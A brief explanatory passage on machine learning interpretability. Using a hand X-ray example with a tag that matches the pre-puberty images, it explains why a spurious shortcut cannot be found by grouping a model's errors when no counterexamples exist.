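Finding a shortcut by grouping errors also requires counterexamples, which are images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the hand X-rays, the tag appeared on all the pre-puberty images and no others, so relying on it would cause no errors on new images tagged the same way. An analyst with only such images could find the tag by examining what the model uses when it is right, but not from its mistakes.
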